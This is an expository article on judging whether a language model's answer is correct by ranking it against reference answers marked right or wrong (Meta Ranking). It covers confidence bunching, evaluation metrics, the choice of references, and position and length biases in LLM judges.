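# Judging whether an answer is correct by ranking it against reference answers already marked right or wrong

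## The problem of judging an answer without an answer key

A language model has answered a new question from an economics exam, and nobody has the answer key. A teacher has already marked five of the model's answers to other questions from the same course, two as right and three as wrong. Someone who wants to use the new answer can compare it with each of these five, ask each time which answer is more likely to be correct, and infer from its rank among them whether it is right.

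Reference answers need marking only once, and can then be used to judge answers to many new questions. Liu, Kou and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of the method, which they call Meta Ranking, in *Enabling Weak LLMs to Judge Response Reliability via Meta Ranking*. They worked mainly with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with five practice questions per subject. They had the model answer those five, checked its choices against the known answers, and used the five marked answers for all the other questions in the subject. An answer key would instead require someone competent to solve every new question, so a thousand questions in one subject would take a thousand solutions rather than five marks. Where solving the questions is easy, there is little reason to ask the model in the first place.

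### The terms and the core hypothesis

The target answer is the new answer together with its question. The reference answers are the old ones, each with its question and its mark of correct or incorrect. The answer key, which is missing, is the known right answer to the target's question. The generator is the model that wrote all these answers. The judge makes the comparisons and may be a person or a model. A model judge can be smaller than the generator. For example, Liu and colleagues used Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, to judge answers by LLaMA-2, with 7 billion.

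In absolute grading, the judge decides whether a single answer is correct, or scores it from 0 to 1. In a same-question comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to one question, though both may be wrong. In a cross-question comparison, the judge sees answers to different questions, such as a target answer on price elasticity and a reference answer on exchange rates, and picks the one more likely to be correct. Because the marked reference answers belong to old questions, only a cross-question comparison can use them to judge an answer to a new one.

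Meta Ranking rests on Liu and colleagues' hypothesis that an answer's reliability can be judged by comparing it with answers of known reliability. If the judge ranks the economics answer above a reference that the teacher marked right, that is strong evidence that the answer is right, and ranking it below a reference marked wrong is strong evidence that it is wrong. The other outcomes are weaker evidence, because an answer that beats a wrong one may also be wrong, and an answer that loses to a right one may still be right. Meta Ranking combines the comparisons in a weighted vote to reach a verdict.

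Ranking an answer against marked reference answers does not logically guarantee a correct judgment. A ranking alone does not show where right answers end and wrong ones begin, so the reference answers' marks provide that cutoff. But the judge must rank the answers without an answer key, so the method works only to the extent that the ranking tracks correctness across questions.

### Why people turned to comparison

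Absolute grading, which scores each answer and accepts every one above a cut-off, is difficult because the scores bunch together. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) asked GPT-4 to answer questions from twelve datasets and give a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. It gave exactly 0.9 for half of the examples, so any cut-off accepts or rejects all of them together, right or wrong. Changing the prompt made little difference across 24 versions, including ones that used verbal categories such as "not sure" or step-by-step reasoning. Mixing in a small amount of the probability that a second model, Llama 2, gave to its own answer did help. Even a weight of 0.001 worked well, and a weight that small can do little except separate answers that GPT-4 had scored equally.

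Two years later, the same three researchers used this finding as the basis for a comparison method. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) suggest that models have trouble telling 85% confidence from 90% because they see few realistic examples of graded confidence in training. Deciding which of two answers deserves more confidence may be easier, since the second answer provides a fixed point. Liu and colleagues add that overconfidence should not tilt the result, because the judge considers target and reference on equal terms. That is plausible if the judge overrates all answers equally, but if it overrates only some, such as long ones, the comparison would still be biased.

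Judges also bunch their scores when rating someone else's work. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, took 5,000 prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, and had twelve models rate each response on its own. On a scale of 1 to 10, two of the strongest judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. "Rejected" here means less preferred, and many of those responses may have been correct, so the averages are evidence of bunching but only weak evidence that the judges missed errors. Ties show the bunching more clearly. Llama 70B scored the chosen response strictly higher in 61.2% of pairs and at least as high in 88.3%, so the scores tied in about 27% of pairs. Ratings also varied when the researchers sampled ten for the same response. Even the most consistent judges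 gave their own most frequent rating only 70 to 80% of the time.

A finer scale helps less than expected. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 responses from 0 to 100. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, mostly multiples of five, making the scale equivalent to one with 7 to 12 equally used levels. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that written confidence scores for mathematics answers gave 15 to 22 usable cut-offs, compared with 372 for the alternative it proposed.

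Newer models vary a great deal in how well their confidence tracks correctness. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on questions about satellite records and collected a confidence with every answer. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 79% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5 and 67% for Gemini 3 Flash, counting ties as half; guessing would give 50%. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's high confidence was about right: it stated an average of 97.9 out of 100 and got 97.1% of answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost equally confident, at 97.8, but got 84.3% right.

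A judge that gives two responses the same score can sometimes still tell which is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score each response in 7,000 pairs separately, then asked it directly which was better. Separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs and direct comparison in 3.9%. Agreement with the reference labels, counting a tie as half right, rose from 60.5% with separate scores to 80.6% with direct comparison. In the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied although the labels favoured one response, direct comparison nearly always produced a decision, with 78.5% accuracy. GPT-5 could therefore make many of the distinctions missing from its scores. However, the sample includes 500 easy pairs with one deliberately bad response. The two responses in each pair also answer the same question, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 could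 draw equally fine distinctions across questions. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another setting, where the better of two judges at ranking was worse at scoring because it clustered its scores at 0 and 9.

Comparing answers also has problems. Judges that are allowed to declare a tie often do. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models comparing the relevance of two documents called between about 24% and more than 45% of pairs equal, though they were usually right when they did choose. Gondara and colleagues found that some judges favoured whichever response was in a particular position. An alternative is to keep absolute grading but use the model's probabilities for each possible score instead of the single score it prints. Girrbach and colleagues gained up to five percentage points of accuracy with this method, but it requires access to those probabilities,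 which many commercial models have not offered.

### Measuring a judge on 100 answers

Measuring how good a judge is requires a test set with an answer key that is hidden from the judge. The example below uses the proportions of right and wrong answers from Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which LLaMA-2 answered 34.37% of the MMLU questions correctly, so about 66 of every 100 answers are wrong. The judge's verdicts are invented for illustration.

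| | Answer is incorrect | Answer is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls it incorrect | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Judge calls it correct | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The error rate is the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, here 66%. The choice of judge doesn't affect it.

Precision and recall measure how well the judge finds incorrect answers. Precision is the share of the answers called incorrect that are incorrect, here 48 of 60, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the incorrect answers that the judge caught, here 48 of 66, or 0.73. A judge can raise precision but lower recall by flagging only the most blatant errors, or raise recall but lower precision by flagging nearly everything. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. Here it is 0.76. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that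 match the key, here 48 + 22 = 70 out of 100.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to scores and needs no cut-off. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. For a judge who compares answers directly, the corresponding measure is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the judge ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. The two measures are equal when the comparisons follow from one consistent set of scores.

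We can also compute an AUROC from the table by treating the two verdicts as a high and a low score. Of the 34 × 66 = 2,244 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the judge puts 22 × 48 = 1,056 in the right order and 12 × 18 = 216 in the wrong order, and the other 972 tie. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,056 + 486) / 2,244, or 0.69.

Uninformative scores and identical scores both give an AUROC of 0.5, so bunching pulls it toward 0.5. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 1B stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions and reached an AUROC of 0.498. In 2023 experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, GPT-4 gave half of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and averaged an AUROC of 0.65. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found 87 to 97% of responses at the top of the scale, but AUROCs still ranged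 from 0.527 to 0.683 because the few remaining responses carried some signal.

How good is an F1 of 0.76? The same 100 answers can test two rules that involve no reading at all.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Call everything incorrect | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Toss a coin | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

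Calling every answer incorrect beats the judge on F1, because it catches every error and, with about two thirds of the answers wrong, has a precision of 0.66. Its accuracy is four points lower than the judge's. Only precision and AUROC clearly show that the judge has learned something from the answers, and precision has to be compared with the 0.66 baseline to show it. The baselines depend on how often the generator is wrong. If only 10 answers in 100 were wrong, calling everything incorrect would have a precision of 0.10, and the rule to beat on accuracy would be calling everything correct, at 0.90. Real systems can score below such rules. In tests by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, two of the twelve models scored lower than a rule that always gave the most common answer.

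Liu and colleagues set their baseline, "random selection", at a precision of 0.50, which is the accuracy of a coin toss. On LLaMA-2's answers, the precision of a coin toss is about 0.66 when counted over the answers it flags as incorrect. Their scores are "micro" scores, however, and if that means pooling both verdicts, precision equals accuracy and 0.50 is correct for a coin toss. On either reading, calling every answer incorrect scores about 0.66, so the 0.77 they report with Phi-2 as judge is 11 points better than a rule that ignores the answers. They also offer F1 scores as evidence that their judges do not simply call most answers incorrect. An F1 score can support that only when compared with the F1 of calling every answer incorrect, which in this example is the highest in the table.

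## Choosing and labelling the reference answers

The economics teacher's five marked answers all belong to other questions. A reference answer can also belong to the same question as the target. This makes the judge's task easier, because the facts and the difficulty are the same for both answers, but somebody has to supply references for every new question.

### References that answer the same question

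An early example is *TruthfulQA* (2021), in which Lin, Hilton and Evans tested whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Each of its 817 questions comes with a list of true answers and a list of false ones. To score a model's answer automatically, they compared it with every answer on both lists, using similarity metrics such as ROUGE, which counts shared words, and BLEURT, a model trained to imitate human ratings. The score is the highest similarity to any true answer minus the highest similarity to any false one. For example, if a model's answer about cracking one's knuckles has a similarity of 0.6 to the closest true answer and 0.7 to the closest false one, its score is −0.1 and it counts as false.

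The false answers provide the cut-off, because with true answers alone we couldn't tell whether a similarity of 0.6 is high enough to mark an answer correct. But similar wording is a weak guide to truth. "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and "cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" contradict each other despite sharing almost all their words.

Later methods replaced the similarity measure with a language model that ranks answers. In *LINKAGE* (2024), the model receives the question, the new answer, and a list of reference answers sorted from best to worst. It places the new answer in the list, and the answer's position is its score.

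*MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks several candidate answers, using different methods for factual and open questions. For a factual question, one model extracts the key points from a reference answer. A second model estimates the probability that the candidate implies each point and the probability that it contradicts it. The candidate's score is the average, over all points, of the first probability minus the second. For an open question, such as one about the themes of a poem, a model writes sample answers at five levels of quality, and the judge uses these as a guide when ranking the candidates. On the open questions in one English dataset, the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with the human order, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.69 for a plain ranking by the same model. Each question had only two to four candidates. Nobody corrected the sample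 answers, and the researchers list poor samples among the causes of the 200 errors they reviewed.

All these methods need material for each new question. TruthfulQA needs true and false answers, LINKAGE needs a sorted list of answers, and MinosEval needs a reference answer from which a model can produce the rest. For a factual question, that reference answer is an answer key, so a grader can check the target against it directly. Cross-question references need no material for the new question, but they need a judge that can compare answers about unrelated facts, and they must resemble the targets closely enough for the comparison to be fair.

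### Which model should write the references

In Meta Ranking, the same generator writes the references and the targets. Liu and colleagues marked a reference +1 if its letter matched the answer key and −1 otherwise.

Copying the correct references from an answer key and taking only the wrong ones from the generator would make the two kinds differ in style as well as in correctness. A judge biased toward the key's polished style would then rank the correct references above nearly every target, including the correct targets.

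Using one generator for the target and reference answers also helps when that generator is the judge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' marks on 1,200 answers by six models with the verdicts of five of those models acting as judges. On average, judges passed incorrect answers more often when they had written the answers themselves. This bias favours the target in every comparison if the judge wrote only the target, but if it also wrote the references, the bias applies to both sides and should partly cancel out.

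References also go out of date when the generator changes. When Liu and colleagues used Meta Ranking to filter a model's training data, they had the model answer the reference questions again after each pass through the data, so that the references reflected its current abilities.

### How many references, and in what mix

Liu and colleagues also tried using only the first of the five practice answers in each subject, and precision fell slightly. Using fewer references reduces the judge's work because it makes one comparison per reference, so a thousand targets take 5,000 comparisons with five references and 1,000 with one. But Liu and colleagues tested only one answer per subject as the single reference, so we can't tell how much precision depends on which answer is used. Guaranteeing a bound on the error rate also takes more references than voting does.

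Liu and colleagues describe no step that balances right and wrong references. LLaMA-2 answered 34% of the test questions correctly. If each of its five practice answers per subject independently had the same chance of being right, all five would be wrong in 12% of subjects (0.656⁵). The chance of this happening in at least one of the eight MMLU subjects they tested is about 65%. Conversely, a generator that is right 90% of the time would produce no wrong answers in 59% of five-answer sets.

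If the references are all right or all wrong, we can learn less from the comparisons. For example, beating a wrong reference is only weak evidence that an answer is correct, so beating five wrong references can never be strong evidence.

The remedy is to keep marking answers until the set contains both correct and wrong ones. Finding two correct answers takes about six questions on average if the generator is 34% accurate, and finding two wrong ones takes about 20 if it is 90% accurate. Choosing the mix deliberately means that the share of wrong references no longer estimates the generator's error rate. The mix also changes the pass mark in Meta Ranking's vote.

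A one-sided set of references is enough for some purposes. When filtering training data, Liu and colleagues marked every reference +1 and kept the examples that compared well with the references. This picks out the relatively good examples, but it can't establish that any of them is correct.

### How difficult the references should be

A comparison is of little use if its outcome is almost certain beforehand. Take a reference that is obviously right, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and suppose that a correct target beats it 5% of the time and an incorrect target 1% of the time. If we compare one correct and one incorrect target with it, both get the same result in about 94% of cases, so the reference rarely separates them. Now suppose that correct targets beat a harder reference 70% of the time and incorrect ones 30%. Both get the same result in only 42% of cases, and in 49% the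 correct target wins while the incorrect one loses. (These percentages are invented.)

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a related setting. Some benchmarks rank models by comparing each one's responses with those of a single fixed model, called the anchor. The researchers used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on the 750 prompts of the benchmark Arena-Hard v2.0, and checked each resulting ranking against one based on comparisons between all pairs of models. With five judges, the all-pairs rankings alone took about 866,000 comparisons.

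The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor with every judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.96 for the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a middling model. (Another table gives 0.84 and 0.98 for the worst and best anchors, the same gap.) The second-worst anchor was Llama 4 Maverick, a model near the bottom of the ranking.

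Extreme anchors do badly because their comparisons are lopsided. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those results don't show which of the losing models was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the highest figure. Anchors with more informative prompts generally gave better rankings (R² = 0.59).

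A poor anchor also increases the number of prompts a benchmark needs. A standard test needs 617 informative prompts to reliably detect that one model beats another in 55% of informative cases. Getting that many takes about 1,010 prompts in total with the best anchor and about 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains.

This study ranks whole models, using hundreds of same-question comparisons for each. Its findings apply only by analogy to verdicts on single answers, where the references come from other questions. Lopsided comparisons should be a problem there too, but the study's numbers may not apply. The aims also differ slightly, since an anchor has to separate any two models while a marked reference only has to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In the invented example, a win over "Paris" is very rare, but it is stronger evidence of correctness than a win over the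 harder reference. It is five times as likely for a correct target as for an incorrect one, compared with 2.3 times for the harder reference.

Whether an anchor is middling depends on the targets it is compared with. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a group of strong models needs a stronger anchor. By analogy, suitable references may be correct answers to questions that the generator often gets wrong, and wrong answers that look plausible.

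References can be too hard for the judge to assess. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges working without a reference agreed with experts mainly on questions that the judges could answer themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o had to pick which of two answers was correct, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others. A judge that mistakes a plausible wrong reference for a right one will rank correct targets below it, and because the reference is marked wrong, each loss will count as strong evidence that the target is wrong too.

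### Who marks the answers, and how marks go wrong

A wrong mark on a reference affects every target in that subject, because they all share the same references. If each mark has a 5% chance of being wrong, a set of five references has a 23% chance of containing at least one wrong mark.

Matching letters against an answer key is easy and consistent, but it ignores the reasoning. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question asked which of two actions was clearly wrong, faking a stomach ache to leave work early or locking one's parents' gun safe while they slept. LLaMA-2 chose the option that only the first was wrong, which matched the key, but its explanation was that faking the stomach ache was not clearly wrong and locking the safe was. Liu and colleagues still counted the answer as true, and Meta Ranking classified it as reliable. This answer was a target rather than a reference,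 but they marked their references by the same rule.

Lucky correct answers may be common when the generator is weak. Guessing among four options gives 25% correct, and LLaMA-2 got 34%. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew about 12.5% of the answers and guessed another 22% correctly, so almost two thirds of its correct answers were lucky. Real models don't guess this evenly, so the figure is only a rough guide. A judge that reads the explanations may rightly rank a lucky answer low, and wrong targets will then rank above a reference marked correct.

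Answer keys contain errors too. The chat benchmark MT-Bench supplies reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Anyone who marked answers against those references would have passed some wrong answers and failed some correct ones.

They also tested how a wrong reference answer to the same question affects a judge. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' kappa with the experts was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a correct reference written by a person, and 0.21 with a reference that people had deliberately altered to be wrong. In that experiment, the judge saw the wrong answer and treated it as an answer key. In Meta Ranking, the judge never sees whether a reference is marked right or wrong, so a wrong mark doesn't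 change the comparisons. It does affect the vote, because wins and losses against that reference get the wrong weight.

Careful human marking takes effort and still leaves doubtful cases. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, three annotators marked each answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and a single error made the whole answer incorrect. All three gave the same firm verdict on 54% of the answers. The researchers dropped another 14% that ended with no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". Dropping doubtful references makes sense, since any mark on them would be arbitrary. But some target answers will also be doubtful in actual use, so testing a judge only on clear cases probably overstates how good it is.

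Correct references written by GPT-4o and verified by people gave a kappa of 0.61, fairly close to the 0.69 for human-written ones. This suggests that a model can draft the reference answers as long as a competent person checks them.

The marks also determine what the judge's verdict means. Liu and colleagues built a system that passes doubtful questions from a cheap model to a stronger one, and tried two ways of marking the cheap model's reference answers. One marked whether the answer was correct. The other subtracted the stronger model's score on the same question, so an answer got a positive mark only where the stronger model did worse. On the English exam questions, with LLaMA-2 as the cheap model and GPT-3.5 as the stronger one, accuracy was 48.6% when marking by correctness and 44.3% when marking by difference. But marking by difference saved money. Across all their tasks, the system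 used 24% of the tokens that GPT-3.5 would have needed alone, compared with 42% when marking by correctness.

### A checklist for building a set

1. Write down what counts as correct before marking anything, including whether a right answer with wrong reasoning passes.
2. Choose questions from the same subject and source as the targets, and keep them out of any later test.
3. Have the current generator answer them with the same prompt as the targets. Repeat this when the model or the prompt changes.
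4. Check the answer key itself, then have two people mark the answers independently. Drop the cases they cannot settle, and record how many there were.
5. Continue until the set has at least two correct and two incorrect answers. Keep the marks on all the answers, including the surplus ones, because the full sample still estimates the error rate.
6. Have the judge compare every correct reference with every incorrect one, without showing it the marks. Two correct and three incorrect references make six comparisons. If the judge often prefers the incorrect answer, recheck the marks and then consider another judge. Removing only the references that the judge gets wrong would hide its weakness.
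7. Compare each reference with about ten other marked answers, and replace any that wins or loses almost every time. A small trial can be enough: Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated how informative each anchor was from ten prompts and three models, and the estimates had a correlation above 0.86 with the full results.

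## Comparing the new answer with each reference

In Meta Ranking, the judge compares the target with one reference at a time. Liu and colleagues give the judge two questions, each with its answer, and ask it to compare how correct the answers are. They tell it to consider whether the facts are right (accuracy), whether the answer addresses the question (relevance), whether it leaves out anything important (completeness) and whether it is easy to follow (clarity). The judge replies 1 if the first answer is more correct, 2 if the second is, and 3 if they are equally valid. If the target came first, a program records 1 as "better" (+1), 3 as "equal" (0) and 2 as "worse" (−1).

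Of the four criteria, only accuracy measures whether an answer is correct. A wrong answer can still be relevant, complete and clear, though an irrelevant one can't be correct. On an exam question, a correct answer of "B" with no explanation may be ranked below a wrong answer with a clear one. Asking only which answer is more likely to be correct would fit the purpose better.

The wording of the third option also matters. For GPT models it is "equally valid or invalid", but for smaller judges such as Phi-2 it is only "equally valid", which doesn't fit two wrong answers.

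The program also has to find the verdict in the reply. A common shortcut is to look only at the probabilities of the first word or symbol, without letting the judge write anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. In 924 such cases, swapping the two answers changed the winner 89.7% of the time with the shortcut, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished its reply. It is safer to let the judge finish and then search for the number.

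### Allowing ties or forcing a choice

When two answers are both right or both wrong, neither is more correct than the other. If the generator is right 34% of the time, this happens in about 55% of comparisons between a target and a randomly chosen reference (0.34² + 0.66²), so a perfectly accurate judge would declare a tie more than half the time. Forcing a choice still makes sense if the question is which answer is more likely to be correct, because a judge that can't tell whether either is right may still have more evidence for one. However, the judge may choose based on style instead.

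Judges often misuse the tie option. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four Llama and Qwen models pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well. The models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although they gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring them separately. Some small models declare ties too often. In *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?* (2026), Qwen2.5 1.5B declared a tie in 69% of the pairs that had a better option, but in only 35% of the real ties. A Gemma model identified none of the real ties.

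*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as appropriate when people see no clear winner, and as a loss of resolution when they agree on one. The marked references allow a similar check, since a tie loses information when one reference is correct and the other incorrect, but not when both are correct. If a judge ties most pairs of one correct and one incorrect reference, forcing a choice is worth trying.

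### Judging each pair in both orders

Many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. If a judge always chose the first answer and the target always came first, every target would beat every reference. Liu and colleagues don't describe swapping the order of the answers.

The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the target first and then second, and record a win or loss only if both replies favour the same answer:

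| Reply with target first | Reply with target second | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | better |
| 2 | 1 | worse |
| 1 | 1 | equal: the judge chose the first position twice |
| 2 | 2 | equal: the judge chose the second position twice |
| 3 | 3 | equal |

If one reply is a tie and the other is not, a cautious rule also records "equal".

How often verdicts flip depends on the judge and on how close the two items are. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models decide which of two school texts was easier to read, and compared the verdicts with teachers' rankings. Because the two texts are about different things, the task is closer to comparing answers to different questions than to the usual test, which compares two answers to the same question. The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped for three of the models.

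| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 16% | 27% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 34% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 91% | 54% |

Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm when the aim is to rank many texts, because the errors average out. Even Gemma-3-4B's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers'. Flips do more damage to a verdict on one target, which averages over only a handful of comparisons, especially when they occur between a right and a wrong answer.

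Larger models are often less biased, but not always. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A small gap doesn't rule out flips, because flips toward the first and second positions cancel out in this measure.

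Measuring a judge's position bias once and then correcting for it probably wouldn't work, because the direction of the bias changes with the task. Among the pairs where GPT-5.4-mini's verdict flipped in Brocai and Becker's study, it had favoured the first text in 97% of the readability pairs but only 3% of the student essay pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test. But on the news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second position both times in 794 of 908 order-dependent cases, and the first position both times in only one.

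Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal order bias. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test-retest reliability above 0.95, although both had gaps of more than 10 points. Repetition can reveal random variation, which exists even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make replies repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge gave differing verdicts on about 21% of items over ten runs, and another did so on about 7.5%.

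In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had each of 29 closely matched pairs judged 50 times and found that 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their pair. The order within each pair was random, so this figure mixes chance with position bias. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. Less closely matched pairs should need fewer runs.

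Verdicts that stay the same when the two documents swap places can be quite accurate. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* counted a pair as a tie if the judge's preference flipped after the swap, so its many ties don't show that judges often declare ties. With Gemma as the judge, 44% of pairs were ties of this kind, but 89% of the remaining verdicts were correct. Gemma's stated confidence would have been a poor substitute for swapping, since it averaged 0.98 on correct verdicts and 0.96 on incorrect ones.

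### Length, style and the case for absolute grading

Comparing answers directly can make a judge more sensitive to irrelevant differences between them. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its facts. The judge preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers directly, but in 9% when it graded each answer separately. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

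A second experiment makes it unlikely that this happens only because absolute scores are too coarse to react to anything. The judges saw one answer that followed all its formatting instructions and another that broke some of them. When the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, particularly if the answer broke only one or two instructions, while absolute grading stayed about as accurate. The prompts already told the judges to consider only the formatting instructions and to ignore length, so adding a similar warning to a Meta Ranking prompt may not help much.

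Newer evidence on length is mixed. For all 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. But that tests whether longer answers usually win, not whether padding can make a wrong answer win. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested padding by lengthening the worse answer in pairs with a verifiable winner. Qwen 3 4B's verdicts were consistent in 74% of cases, or 83% when it reasoned before answering. It is much smaller than most of Norman and colleagues' judges, which may explain part of the difference.

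Neither method has a clear advantage in judging factual support. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, gave three Gemini models 100 pairs of answers about Romanian official documents, along with an English set, and compared the models' choices with people's. The table gives the agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the judge assessed | Language | Absolute grading | Direct comparison |
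|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the document supports the answer | Romanian | 86% | 85% |
| | English | 85% | 88% |
| Whether the answer addresses the question | Romanian | 83% | 90% |
| | English | 69% | 73% |
| Whether the source text is relevant | Romanian | 70% | 65% |
| | English | 85% | 78% |

Factual support is the closest of the three to correctness, and the two methods scored within three points of each other on it for every model and language. Splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each one against the document did better than both, scoring 96% in Romanian and 98% in English with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But that method needs a document, which someone judging an exam answer may not have.

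Landesberg's experiment, in which GPT-5's judgments matched the labels far more often in direct comparison, is the strongest evidence on the other side. The two results are compatible because comparison can reveal small differences in both quality and style. Except for the source texts, all these tests compared answers to the same question. Meta Ranking takes its target and references from one generator, which should reduce differences in tone. But answers to different questions can still differ in length and form, as a proof and a one-line definition do, so a judge biased towards long answers would favour targets whose questions require them.

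### One reference at a time or a whole list

The judge could instead rank the target and all the references in one call, but each answer can then affect how the others are ranked. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one of the answers and asked again. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), ranking a list also amplifies position bias and makes it harder to correct. A target and five references can be listed in 720 orders, compared with two for a pair.

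With separate comparisons, the order of the references doesn't matter, and replacing one doesn't change the results for the others. But comparing each target with N references in both orders takes 2N calls, so a thousand targets with five references take 10,000 calls, compared with 1,000 for absolute grading.

The difference in the amount of text the judge has to process grows with the length of the answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses answers that average about 9,250 tokens, the units of text that models process. At that length, comparing the new answer with each of five references in both orders would take 185,000 tokens for the answers alone. Ranking all six answers in one list would take 55,500, and absolute grading of the new answer would take 9,250.

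It may be possible to skip some of the second calls. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), a simple classifier used a judge's internal activations during the first call to predict whether swapping the order would change the verdict. It beat a baseline without activations for all four judges, but it needs access to the model's internals. Another option, which takes only N calls, is to put the target first for half of the correct references and half of the incorrect ones. This should cancel some of the bias, but it can't identify which verdicts would flip.

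### Which judge to use

JudgeLM-7B, a model trained to judge answers, did worse in Meta Ranking than general models. It was trained on answers to the same question, which Liu and colleagues suspect limited its ability to generalise. Training on cross-question comparisons may work better. Phi-2's precision on Japanese questions rose from 0.34 to 0.55 after such training, but some of the training data came from the same Japanese dataset, so the gain may not carry over to other subjects.

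A model's ability to predict people's preferences is a poor reason to choose it as a judge of correctness. Of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels are based on correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 was near the top on both and picked the correct answer in 95.6% of JudgeBench pairs.

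For translation, Liu and colleagues used COMETKiwi, a model that scores a translation against the source sentence alone. The translation with the higher score counts as better. Because each translation is scored separately, there is no order to swap and each reference needs scoring only once, so a thousand targets and five references take 1,005 scorings. But this is absolute grading, with the references' scores serving as the cut-off.

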